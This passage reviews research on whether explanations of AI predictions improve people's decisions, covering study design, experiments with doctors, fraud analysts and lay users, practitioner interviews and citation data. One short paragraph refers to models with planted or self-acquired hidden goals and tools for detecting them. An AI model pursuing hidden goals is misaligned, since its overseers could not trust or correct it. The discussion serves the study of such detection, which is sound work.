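*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies, published between 2018 and 2021, that had found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 7 consistently used the same rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers, and 25 did not. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. When participants have to guess what counts as a good answer, they will guess differently, and researchers cannot tell whether someone decided badly or was pursuing a different goal.

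If researchers in such a study assign the warning at random and accuracy rises, they can still conclude that the warning caused the rise. But they cannot claim that participants used the warning badly, or that the effect would be the same for auditors who care more about misses.

Asking participants for their beliefs as well as their decisions reveals more about where they go wrong. An auditor might report the probability q that a model is toxic and receive a penalty of (q − s)², where s is 1 for a toxic model and 0 for a clean one. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she thinks the chance is 30%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying so, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying zero.

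When 5% of models are toxic, an auditor who sees a warning should put the chance that the model is toxic at about 30%. An auditor who says 80% has probably confused the share of toxic models that trigger the warning with the share of warnings that are correct. One who says 5% either missed the warning or ignored it. One who says 30% but passes the model, despite the serious consequences of missing a toxic one, understood the evidence and chose the wrong action. The first error calls for a better explanation of the warning's reliability, the second for a more visible warning, and the third for help with the decision. Fully separating these errors takes extra questions, such as what the auditor believed before the warning. Hullman, Kale and Hartline add that any such diagnosis assumes participants understood the instructions.

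Beliefs are also easier to reuse than decisions, because researchers can use the reported probabilities to calculate how well the same auditors would have done under different costs if they had acted on their beliefs.

### Who chooses the task and the costs

Researchers can use decision theory to spot a badly chosen task, but Hullman acknowledges that choosing a good one remains a matter of judgement. She suggests, for instance, that the toxic-data audit would be more actionable if the unknown state were whether a fix based on the SAE's findings reduces toxicity. This changes what counts as success, so a tool might do well on one version of the task and badly on the other.

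The penalties assigned to each outcome need just as much care. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The penalty is 100 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, 0 for a biopsy on a sick patient, and 10 for no biopsy, whether or not the patient is sick. With these numbers, the doctor should perform the biopsy only if she is more than 90% sure the patient has the disease. Few doctors would accept that, since they often order a biopsy because they are unsure, and missing a disease is surely worse than leaving a healthy patient alone. The example is only an illustration, and a later version replaces the numbers with a threshold that someone has to choose. But a physician would probably have noticed the problem at once, and a study using the original numbers would have counted sensible decisions as errors.

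Defining the task is a more specific job for domain experts than joining a project to look at explanations. They can say which decision people face, what those people know when they make it, and how bad each error is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline suggest first running an exploratory study to learn how bad each error is in a real setting, then giving that information to participants in the main experiment.

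Experts don't need to agree on exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 5% toxic models, the warning in the example is useful whenever a miss is between about 2.4 and 85 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the best auditor passes every model regardless of the warning, and above it she flags every model. When the relative harm is uncertain, Hullman, Guo and Ustun propose calculating the value of a signal for every possible threshold and reporting the lowest. This is too strict here, because the lowest value is zero. If an expert could say only that a miss is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, that would be enough to show that the warning is useful.

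A score can't capture some reasons for wanting an explanation. One reader of Jessica Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* observed that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to rely on a model she can't review, even if it is more accurate than she is. Another imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If she learns that the reason is the department's mistreatment of women, she might enrol anyway out of indignation. The explanation would lower her score on the counsellor's measure but let her act on her own values. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researchers have specified the wrong decision problem.

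The information model is the hardest part to supply for the risks that most concern the DeepMind team. Researchers can calculate how much a tool helps find hidden goals they planted themselves. But nobody knows how often future models will have hidden goals of their own, or how often a warning would appear for those models. The toxic-data example shows how much a tool's value can depend on both numbers.

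## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues asked five anaesthesiologists to judge the risk of dangerously low blood oxygen from data recorded during past operations. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and explanations than on their own. However, nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises the experiment for this reason. To learn whether explanations help, researchers have to compare people who see only a prediction with people who see a prediction and an explanation.

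### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent, so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether such transparency protects patients from a bad model. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

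The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then saw predictions for six more cases, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of them also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions from | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
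|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped a little, but even the top of that range is well below the 11 points lost to the biased predictions. With the ordinary model, the heat maps added 1.5 points, with a range of about −2 to 5 based on a rough calculation from the published intervals.

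The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To catch the mistake, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, connect thin bones with old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. A sentence stating that the prediction was based on the patient's age would have been much easier to use, but the experiment didn't include one.

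Doctors did recognise the asthma problem in the pneumonia records, where they saw a rule that covered every patient. A heat map covers only one patient, so someone who sees highlighted bones once can't tell whether the model regularly relies on bones or did so only in that case. Explanations might therefore be more useful to people who review a model before a hospital adopts it than to those who use it at the bedside, though Jabbour's team did not compare the two groups.

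A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that influenced those predictions. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of their sample, as having a low risk of bias.

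### Fraud analysts under artificial and realistic conditions

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much a study's design can matter. The analysts reviewed purchases from an online retailer. A model scores each purchase for risk, and the retailer's system automatically approves the safest and rejects the riskiest, so analysts mostly see the uncertain cases. The explanations came from three feature attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six facts about the purchase that most affected the score.

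In the first experiment, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, and measured accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues then made the conditions more realistic. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, and increased the sample to 500 purchases per condition. They also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost the retailer:

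share lost = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate purchases) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

A legitimate purchase counts as four times its value because the researchers expected the customer to spend another three times that amount later. Blocking it costs 0.8 times its value, since half of blocked customers would not retry and a tenth would never return. These weights came partly from sales data and partly from the analysts.

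| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and model score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
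| Score and randomly chosen facts | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the realistic version, the score made analysts much faster. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from escalating fewer purchases, because the researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy or the amount of revenue lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed analysts.

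The last two rows cover placebo explanations, which test whether any effect of an explanation comes from its content or just its presence. One placebo showed facts chosen at random, and the other showed facts such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts did about as well with these as with the real explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar control, in which doctors unknowingly received shuffled explanations for recommended insulin doses.

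The table also shows why accuracy was a poor measure. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every purchase would be 85% accurate, which is better than every group. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, she would lose about 13% of the revenue, more than any group lost. LIME has both the highest accuracy in 2022 and the highest loss.

Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier team had credited explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. The largest gain from an explanation was 8.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from just below 0 to 18. The score's own effect reversed more clearly, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment to raising it by almost 6 in the second. Analysts who are used to rare fraud probably approved too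 many purchases when half were fraudulent, since they missed between 64% and 75% of the frauds. But the second team changed several things at once, so nobody can say which change mattered most.

The second experiment has weaknesses too. Each condition included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and 38% with TreeSHAP, but a rough interval for the difference runs from a 27-point fall to a 5-point rise. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of their speed with the score. Among the explanations, they saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

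In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for explanations they could check against the rest of the data and their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier purchases. One analyst had saved time by no longer reading explanations that made no sense.

### Radiologists and written reasoning

Language models can explain a diagnosis in a doctor's own terms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in a different format. The middle columns below show the accuracy of GPT-4's first answer and the radiologists' gain, in percentage points, over the group without AI.

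| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain (95% interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw little more than its diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is one of the most encouraging results with experts, but part of the gain may have come from better diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason this way also made it right on one more case in 20. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were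 equally right or equally wrong. On those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 95.8% with five ranked diagnoses, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference.

They also conclude that reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Their data support this when reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. The ranked list may have given doctors the false impression that it covered every possibility. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of radiologists followed the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% followed the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 on its own did better than every group of radiologists, so doctors in this experiment would have scored higher by copying it.

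### Lay participants and overreliance

Overreliance means following an AI system when it is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with three designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. In one design, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. The three designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations could lead people to trust a biased model.

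Researchers have since pooled many such experiments on explainable AI (XAI). Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people classify cases better with an explained prediction than with no help, but that the explanation is not the decisive reason. The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), likewise finds that explanations add only small gains over a prediction alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true average could be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference. These averages give no reason to expect a benefit from adding an explanation to a new product, although the effects may be large in particular settings.

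*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used the design in which people decide first. The analysis covers 283 online participants, who each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants' average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, close to the AI's own accuracy of 73%.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. A written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, with an interval from 2 to 22. Written explanations persuaded people without experience of AI but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. With these explanations, they switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, compared with 51% and 37% for people with experience of AI.

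Many participants barely read the explanations. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation did not comply. The AI had agreed with their first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

Spillner and colleagues designed the study for another purpose and call this analysis exploratory. The groups with text and bar charts also took part in a later round with a different AI, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason they switched more often. Orgad and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that explanations do not reliably improve performance. The claim is reasonable, but the meta-analyses are better evidence for it.

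*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 320 people predicted either a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation from a language model. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

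The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but with 80 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three or four points. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from following wrong predictions. The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance further and lower accuracy, but neither happened. Text written to be extremely persuasive mainly slowed people down, perhaps because they found it unconvincing.

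A team that only wants accurate decisions may do better by having people and AI judge cases independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares explained advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The independent procedure mostly gave more accurate results, but it takes more of people's time and doesn't help them understand or correct the model.

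### Liking, understanding and deciding

People can like an explanation without understanding the model any better, and can understand the model without making better decisions. The fraud analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but their decisions were no better. They also rated the quality of information highest with LIME, although the same analysts had liked LIME least in the first experiment. They rated real explanations differently from placebos, so they could recognise a sensible explanation.

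Understanding is closer to what interpretability researchers usually aim for. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which a language model turned another model's feature attributions into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw attributions in 93% of cases, and tended to understand that model's reasoning much better. But the stories did not change how often people agreed with it.

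A common human-grounded test of an explanation is whether people can use it to predict a model's output. In a 2020 study cited by Amarasinghe and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that neither success on this test nor people's opinions of an explanation predicted how well it helped them make real decisions. A regulator may still want people to understand a model, even if that doesn't improve their decisions.

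### Defining the task before choosing the method

Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, recommend that researchers start from the decision by defining a concrete use case, often with domain experts. Researchers then choose methods that suit it, including baselines that provide no explanation. Finally, they test the methods, starting with rough tests that take little effort and ending with real users on the real task. A team that starts with a favourite method may look for a task on which the method seems to work.

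Chen, Talwalkar and their colleagues applied this to assigning reviewers to scientific papers. A model proposes several reviewers, and a conference organiser picks one. With Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review, they designed a simpler task in which participants matched a summary to the right article. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but their decisions were significantly worse than with the model's score alone. In one example, the highlights missed a phrase about rising river levels, which distinguished the right article from the others.

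The researchers then built a method for this task that highlights similar passages in the two documents. It worked better than both the popular methods and the score alone. This is good evidence for defining the task with an expert, though it comes from a simplified version of the task with stand-in participants. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the new method explains nothing about the model. Chen and Talwalkar acknowledge this and conclude that researchers should consider any information that helps with the decision.

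They also propose a cheap way to screen explanations before recruiting participants. Researchers train a second model on exactly what a participant would see, such as the purchase, the score and the explanation, and measure how well it predicts the correct answer. If adding the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, it probably contains little extra information that people could use. The method's results were consistent with the disappointing results from the fraud analysts. But it can't show how people will react to an explanation, so it would not reveal that confident prose leads them to accept mistakes.

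### When explanations helped

Positive results most often come from studies in which the AI is usually right. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations raised accuracy, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI will improve their answers, even unsupported praise of the AI. A study needs enough wrong predictions to measure whether an explanation also helps people reject them.

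Explanations can also help by giving people information they lack. In one experiment that Hullman and colleagues reanalysed, participants judged whether a text was deceptive, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In another, participants judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. People can usually recognise a positive review unaided, and the explanations added little to what they knew. Explanations may have added little for the fraud analysts too, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts.

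An explanation of a wrong prediction can lead someone to the right answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports cases in which both participants and the AI were initially wrong about a radiology report, but participants moved to the correct answer after seeing why the AI had made its prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider the report instead of just accepting or rejecting the AI's conclusion.

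Any such benefit should also exceed what people gain from simpler information. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing the AI's confidence. Marusich and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people made better decisions when they saw information about a model's uncertainty with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. A confidence score is much easier to produce than an explanation and takes a second to read.

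Practice might change some of these results. The fraud analysts pointed out that they normally receive regular feedback at work, including examples of purchases they judged wrongly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such feedback matters alongside explanations. Marusich's participants received feedback and still got no measurable benefit from explanations, but 20 decisions may be too few to learn when to trust an explanation.

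### Consequences for the expert and task routes

These experiments are discouraging for one way of involving experts, which is to show them a finished explanation and hope they can use it. Jabbour's clinicians and the fraud analysts knew their subjects well, but their knowledge did not make the explanations useful. Wong would have expected this, though the experiments hardly test his proposal to change the explanations. Spitzer's step-by-step reasoning comes closest to testing it. The results are promising, but it is hard to tell how much they come from the reasoning and how much from GPT-4's more accurate diagnoses.

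The experiments support measuring success by people's decisions instead of their opinions, but they also show that choosing a downstream task is not enough. Both fraud experiments used real analysts and real purchases, but they reached different conclusions because they used different fraud rates and different scores. The first team used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, as is normal in machine learning. Somebody who knew the retailer's business could have told them that this would make the task very different from the analysts' usual work.

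Most of this evidence concerns feature attribution, and the written explanations came from simply asking language models for reasons. Neither kind of explanation necessarily shows what happened inside the model. Few experiments have given doctors or other professionals the output of probes, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. The results are also weak evidence about uses in which nobody has to read an explanation, such as the probes that detect cyberattacks in Gemini.

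Researchers could repeat Jabbour's experiment with these newer methods. One group of clinicians would see only the biased prediction. A second group would also see the heat map, and a third would instead see the prediction with a sentence derived from the model's activations, such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age". A fourth group would see an equally fluent sentence that names a false reason. If the third group rejected more of the biased predictions than the others, without rejecting more of the good ones, the method would have helped clinicians in a way that heat maps did not.

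## What practitioners say and what later research takes up

Interviews and surveys cover how practitioners choose an interpretability method, get it running and persuade colleagues to look at the result. Experiments leave out these steps because researchers decide which explanation people see. But interviews and surveys depend on what people say about their own work. Citation records don't depend on such accounts, though they cover only the influences that researchers acknowledge in print.

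### Who uses explanations at work

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) spoke to about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and the others described what their organisations had deployed. The most common users were machine learning engineers, who mainly wanted to debug their models, although advocates had promoted explanations as a way to make models transparent to the public. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the second most common users. Organisations also implicitly treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, and some had an expert check each explanation before users saw it.

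The sample may exaggerate the engineers' share, because the people who described deployed systems were mostly executives, scientists and engineers. The rest were professors who had advised companies. The researchers apparently didn't interview any loan officers.

More recent evidence suggests that practice has changed less than research has. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and they named 16 techniques for it. The team also had a language model classify 617 papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 18% as concerning feature attribution and 31% as concerning concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders. These percentages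 are approximate, because the team checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. Even so, the field seems to put much of its effort into methods that few practitioners use yet.

Practitioners disagree about how well the methods serve them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 26 of the 34 respondents found explanations at least moderately helpful. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who explain language-processing models, ten of them in industry. Of the 15, 11 considered current methods insufficient for their goals. The two results could both be right, because a method can be helpful but insufficient. Both samples are small and self-selected. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts to get 15 interviews, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that people who had found explanations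 useful were more willing to answer.

Self-reported benefits deserve particular caution. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. In their own survey, 15 of the 34 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight either had not tested whether the explanation was faithful to the model or had assumed it was. Another 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which does not test faithfulness.

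### Why self-described experts remain intermediates

Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods. One was formulating the problem. For example, an engineer may know that a model handles customers' complaints badly but not whether to examine the words it relies on, its training data or its activations. Other difficulties arose because these investigations involve several people, often from teams that have no standard way of working together.

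The researchers then tested early design ideas with seven practitioners. They concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates", a term from software design for people who learn enough to get by and then stay at that level. These practitioners could benefit from regular help during their work, however experienced they were, so a single training course would probably not be enough.

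Since everyone worked for the same company, their similar answers may partly reflect its tools and habits. The social side of the problem seems to extend beyond that company. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) conducted 22 interviews with industry practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that interpretability often involves cooperation between people in different roles, who compare their ideas of how a model works. An explanation may have to satisfy the engineer who built the model, the colleague who tests it and the customer who receives its decision.

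The people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed also described practical obstacles. They struggled with unmaintained software libraries and with explanations that took too long to compute for real-time systems. Their usual methods became infeasible on large language models. Some also lacked knowledge of the subject. For example, a language-processing engineer reading an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text may not understand the highlighted terms and may ignore the explanation. This supports working with domain experts, although this engineer might only need an occasional conversation with a doctor.

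### What clinicians want from an explanation

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. Each warning came with explanations from two methods, which sometimes disagreed. For one patient, the first method gave the most weight to the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while the second didn't list it among its three main factors.

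The clinicians were not very concerned about such disagreements as long as the warning was right. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would examine the patient anyway.

However, every warning in the exercise was correct, so the interviews provide little evidence of how clinicians would respond to a persuasive explanation of a wrong warning. Jabbour's experiment with biased chest X-ray models provides better evidence on that.

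Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but the researchers interviewed each person only once. Eleven participants had used decision-support tools without AI and the other three had used no computer-based tool, so all of them were predicting how they would behave.

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies of hospital staff who had seen or used such systems. The staff mostly used explanations to check a system's output against their own judgement. They had trouble reading the plots produced by SHAP, one of the most common feature attribution methods. In one study, a participant worried about having to do "mental gymnastics" at three in the morning. Staff preferred short summaries and simple plots,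 and wanted information they could act on.

Only four of the 16 studies covered systems that hospitals were already using. In one, on a sepsis warning system, physicians generally responded to the alerts whether or not they understood the machine learning behind them. So understanding the model may matter less for adoption than people suggest when they discuss a prototype.

Clinicians may also ask for something different from what they need. A clinician who has never seen a model fail on patients from a different hospital, for instance, might not ask where its training data came from. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the researchers assumed that safe use requires some information clinicians would not think to request, so they interviewed AI experts as well as clinicians. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense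 of AI* uses a similar design, with eight people from each group.

### Why "domain expert" is too coarse a category

Researchers often sort the users of explanations by job or level of expertise. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that this mixes up what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a model's output, though they need very different explanations.

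Suresh and colleagues instead distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. In the case of suspected preeclampsia, the obstetrician has formal knowledge of the disorder and instrumental knowledge of blood pressure monitors. The patient may have neither, but she may be the only one who knows that her headache feels different from her usual ones.

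They describe needs separately, on three levels. The broadest are the long-term goals of understanding a model and trusting it. Below these are seven more specific objectives, such as correcting a model, deciding how to act on its output, justifying a decision to someone else, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The most specific are tasks, such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. A doctor might check a prediction's reliability before acting on it, and a patient's lawyer might check it to contest the resulting decision.

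The category "domain expert" is too coarse. In intensive care, it includes both a newly qualified nurse and a senior doctor. When a warning appears, the nurse may want detailed reasons because she is still learning which signs matter, while the doctor may want them only if the warning contradicts her own assessment. If the hospital asks the doctor to review the model before adopting it, she has the same knowledge but a new objective, which is to find mistakes that affect many patients, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model.

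Rahman and colleagues base the contrast between junior and senior staff on limited evidence. Only two of their 14 participants mentioned experience when discussing who needs explanations, and the one they quote is a senior nurse talking about junior staff. Only three participants had less than ten years of experience, so it would be worth asking more junior clinicians whether they agree.

Suresh and colleagues tested their scheme by applying it to 58 papers on interpretability. This shows that the scheme can describe existing work, but not that using it helps teams build better explanations. The scheme is still useful for recruiting experts, because a team that looks only for "a clinician" could test a bedside tool on someone who would never use it.

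### What the citation record measures

Interpretability can also influence other researchers, who may then build better models. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measured this influence in language processing. The team collected every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, then added the papers that these cited or that cited them, reaching 185,384 in total. A classifier assigned the papers from other venues to research areas. The team also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

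Interpretability papers did well by ordinary citation measures. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas, but this was typical of language processing research. Interpretability papers also often linked parts of the literature that would otherwise be further apart.

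But a researcher can cite a finding without doing anything differently because of it, so a citation doesn't show that the finding had practical influence. Suppose a team reads that a model's middle layers represent grammar and mentions this in its paper's introduction. The citation count rises by one whether the team redesigns those layers in its own model because of the finding or trains the model exactly as planned, in which case the finding may still have changed how the team thinks.

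Mosbach and colleagues partly separated the two by using labels from Semantic Scholar, a database that classifies the purpose of citations. Other papers cited influential interpretability work most often as background, whereas they cited highly cited papers from other areas most often for their methods. Mosbach and colleagues also found that Semantic Scholar recorded a strong influence from at least one interpretability paper on 22 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. They conclude that interpretability findings probably do not drive the most influential work, even when its authors cite them.

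Mosbach and colleagues also found evidence of practical influence. Of 456 papers from other areas that were strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, about a third proposed new methods. However, they define their subject broadly, as "interpretability and analysis", and count work that studies only a model's behaviour. One of their examples is new methods for reducing bias, which cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. Those datasets are useful, but their influence implies little about the value of probes or circuits.

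Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, describe the field's influence as mostly conceptual and state that most citations do not credit the cited work with changing training, architecture or evaluation. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because the 2024 team relied on Semantic Scholar's labels and on papers' titles and abstracts, and so did not establish what each citing team had changed. Researchers could find out by asking a sample of those teams what they would have done without the finding.

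In the survey, 65% of respondents who worked outside interpretability said it had changed their ideas of what models can and cannot do, and 60% said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did. Nearly a third of all respondents considered it unimportant for engineering large language models. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, some respondents rejected the question, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Others often mentioned practical use, and some wanted more collaboration with domain experts.

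These results largely reflect academic influence. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, and 41% were doctoral students. The citation data end before most of the recent work on sparse autoencoders. They also omit uses that companies do not publish, which could include probes that help monitor commercial models every day.

### Barriers and a checklist for researchers

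Orgad and colleagues attribute the shortage of practical results partly to weak rewards for applied work. Conferences accept papers on new methods without asking for an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". This is consistent with the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 77% of the papers proposed new methods and only 11% included user studies. User studies are also slow and expensive, which may be another cause.

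Even researchers who want their work to be useful may not explain how others could use it. At the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. The share could be higher elsewhere, because people who submit to such a workshop have a reason to emphasise practical uses. But one reviewer's flag was enough for a paper to count, and Orgad and colleagues don't report how often reviewers agreed.

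Many interpretability techniques also require specialised software and a detailed understanding of a model's internals. Most need direct access to the model's weights and activations, which companies usually keep private for their most capable models. This restriction matters most for outside auditors and customers, since the companies themselves have full access. The restriction may also help explain why feature attribution remains popular. Everyone Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used methods that change the input and observe how the output changes, which works without the weights.

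Orgad and colleagues end with a checklist of six steps for researchers. Practitioners' accounts support some of the steps much better than others.

| Step | What practitioners report | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Define a clear goal | Difficulty formulating the problem (Ashtari and colleagues); no framework for deciding why they want an explanation (Bhatt and colleagues) | Strong |
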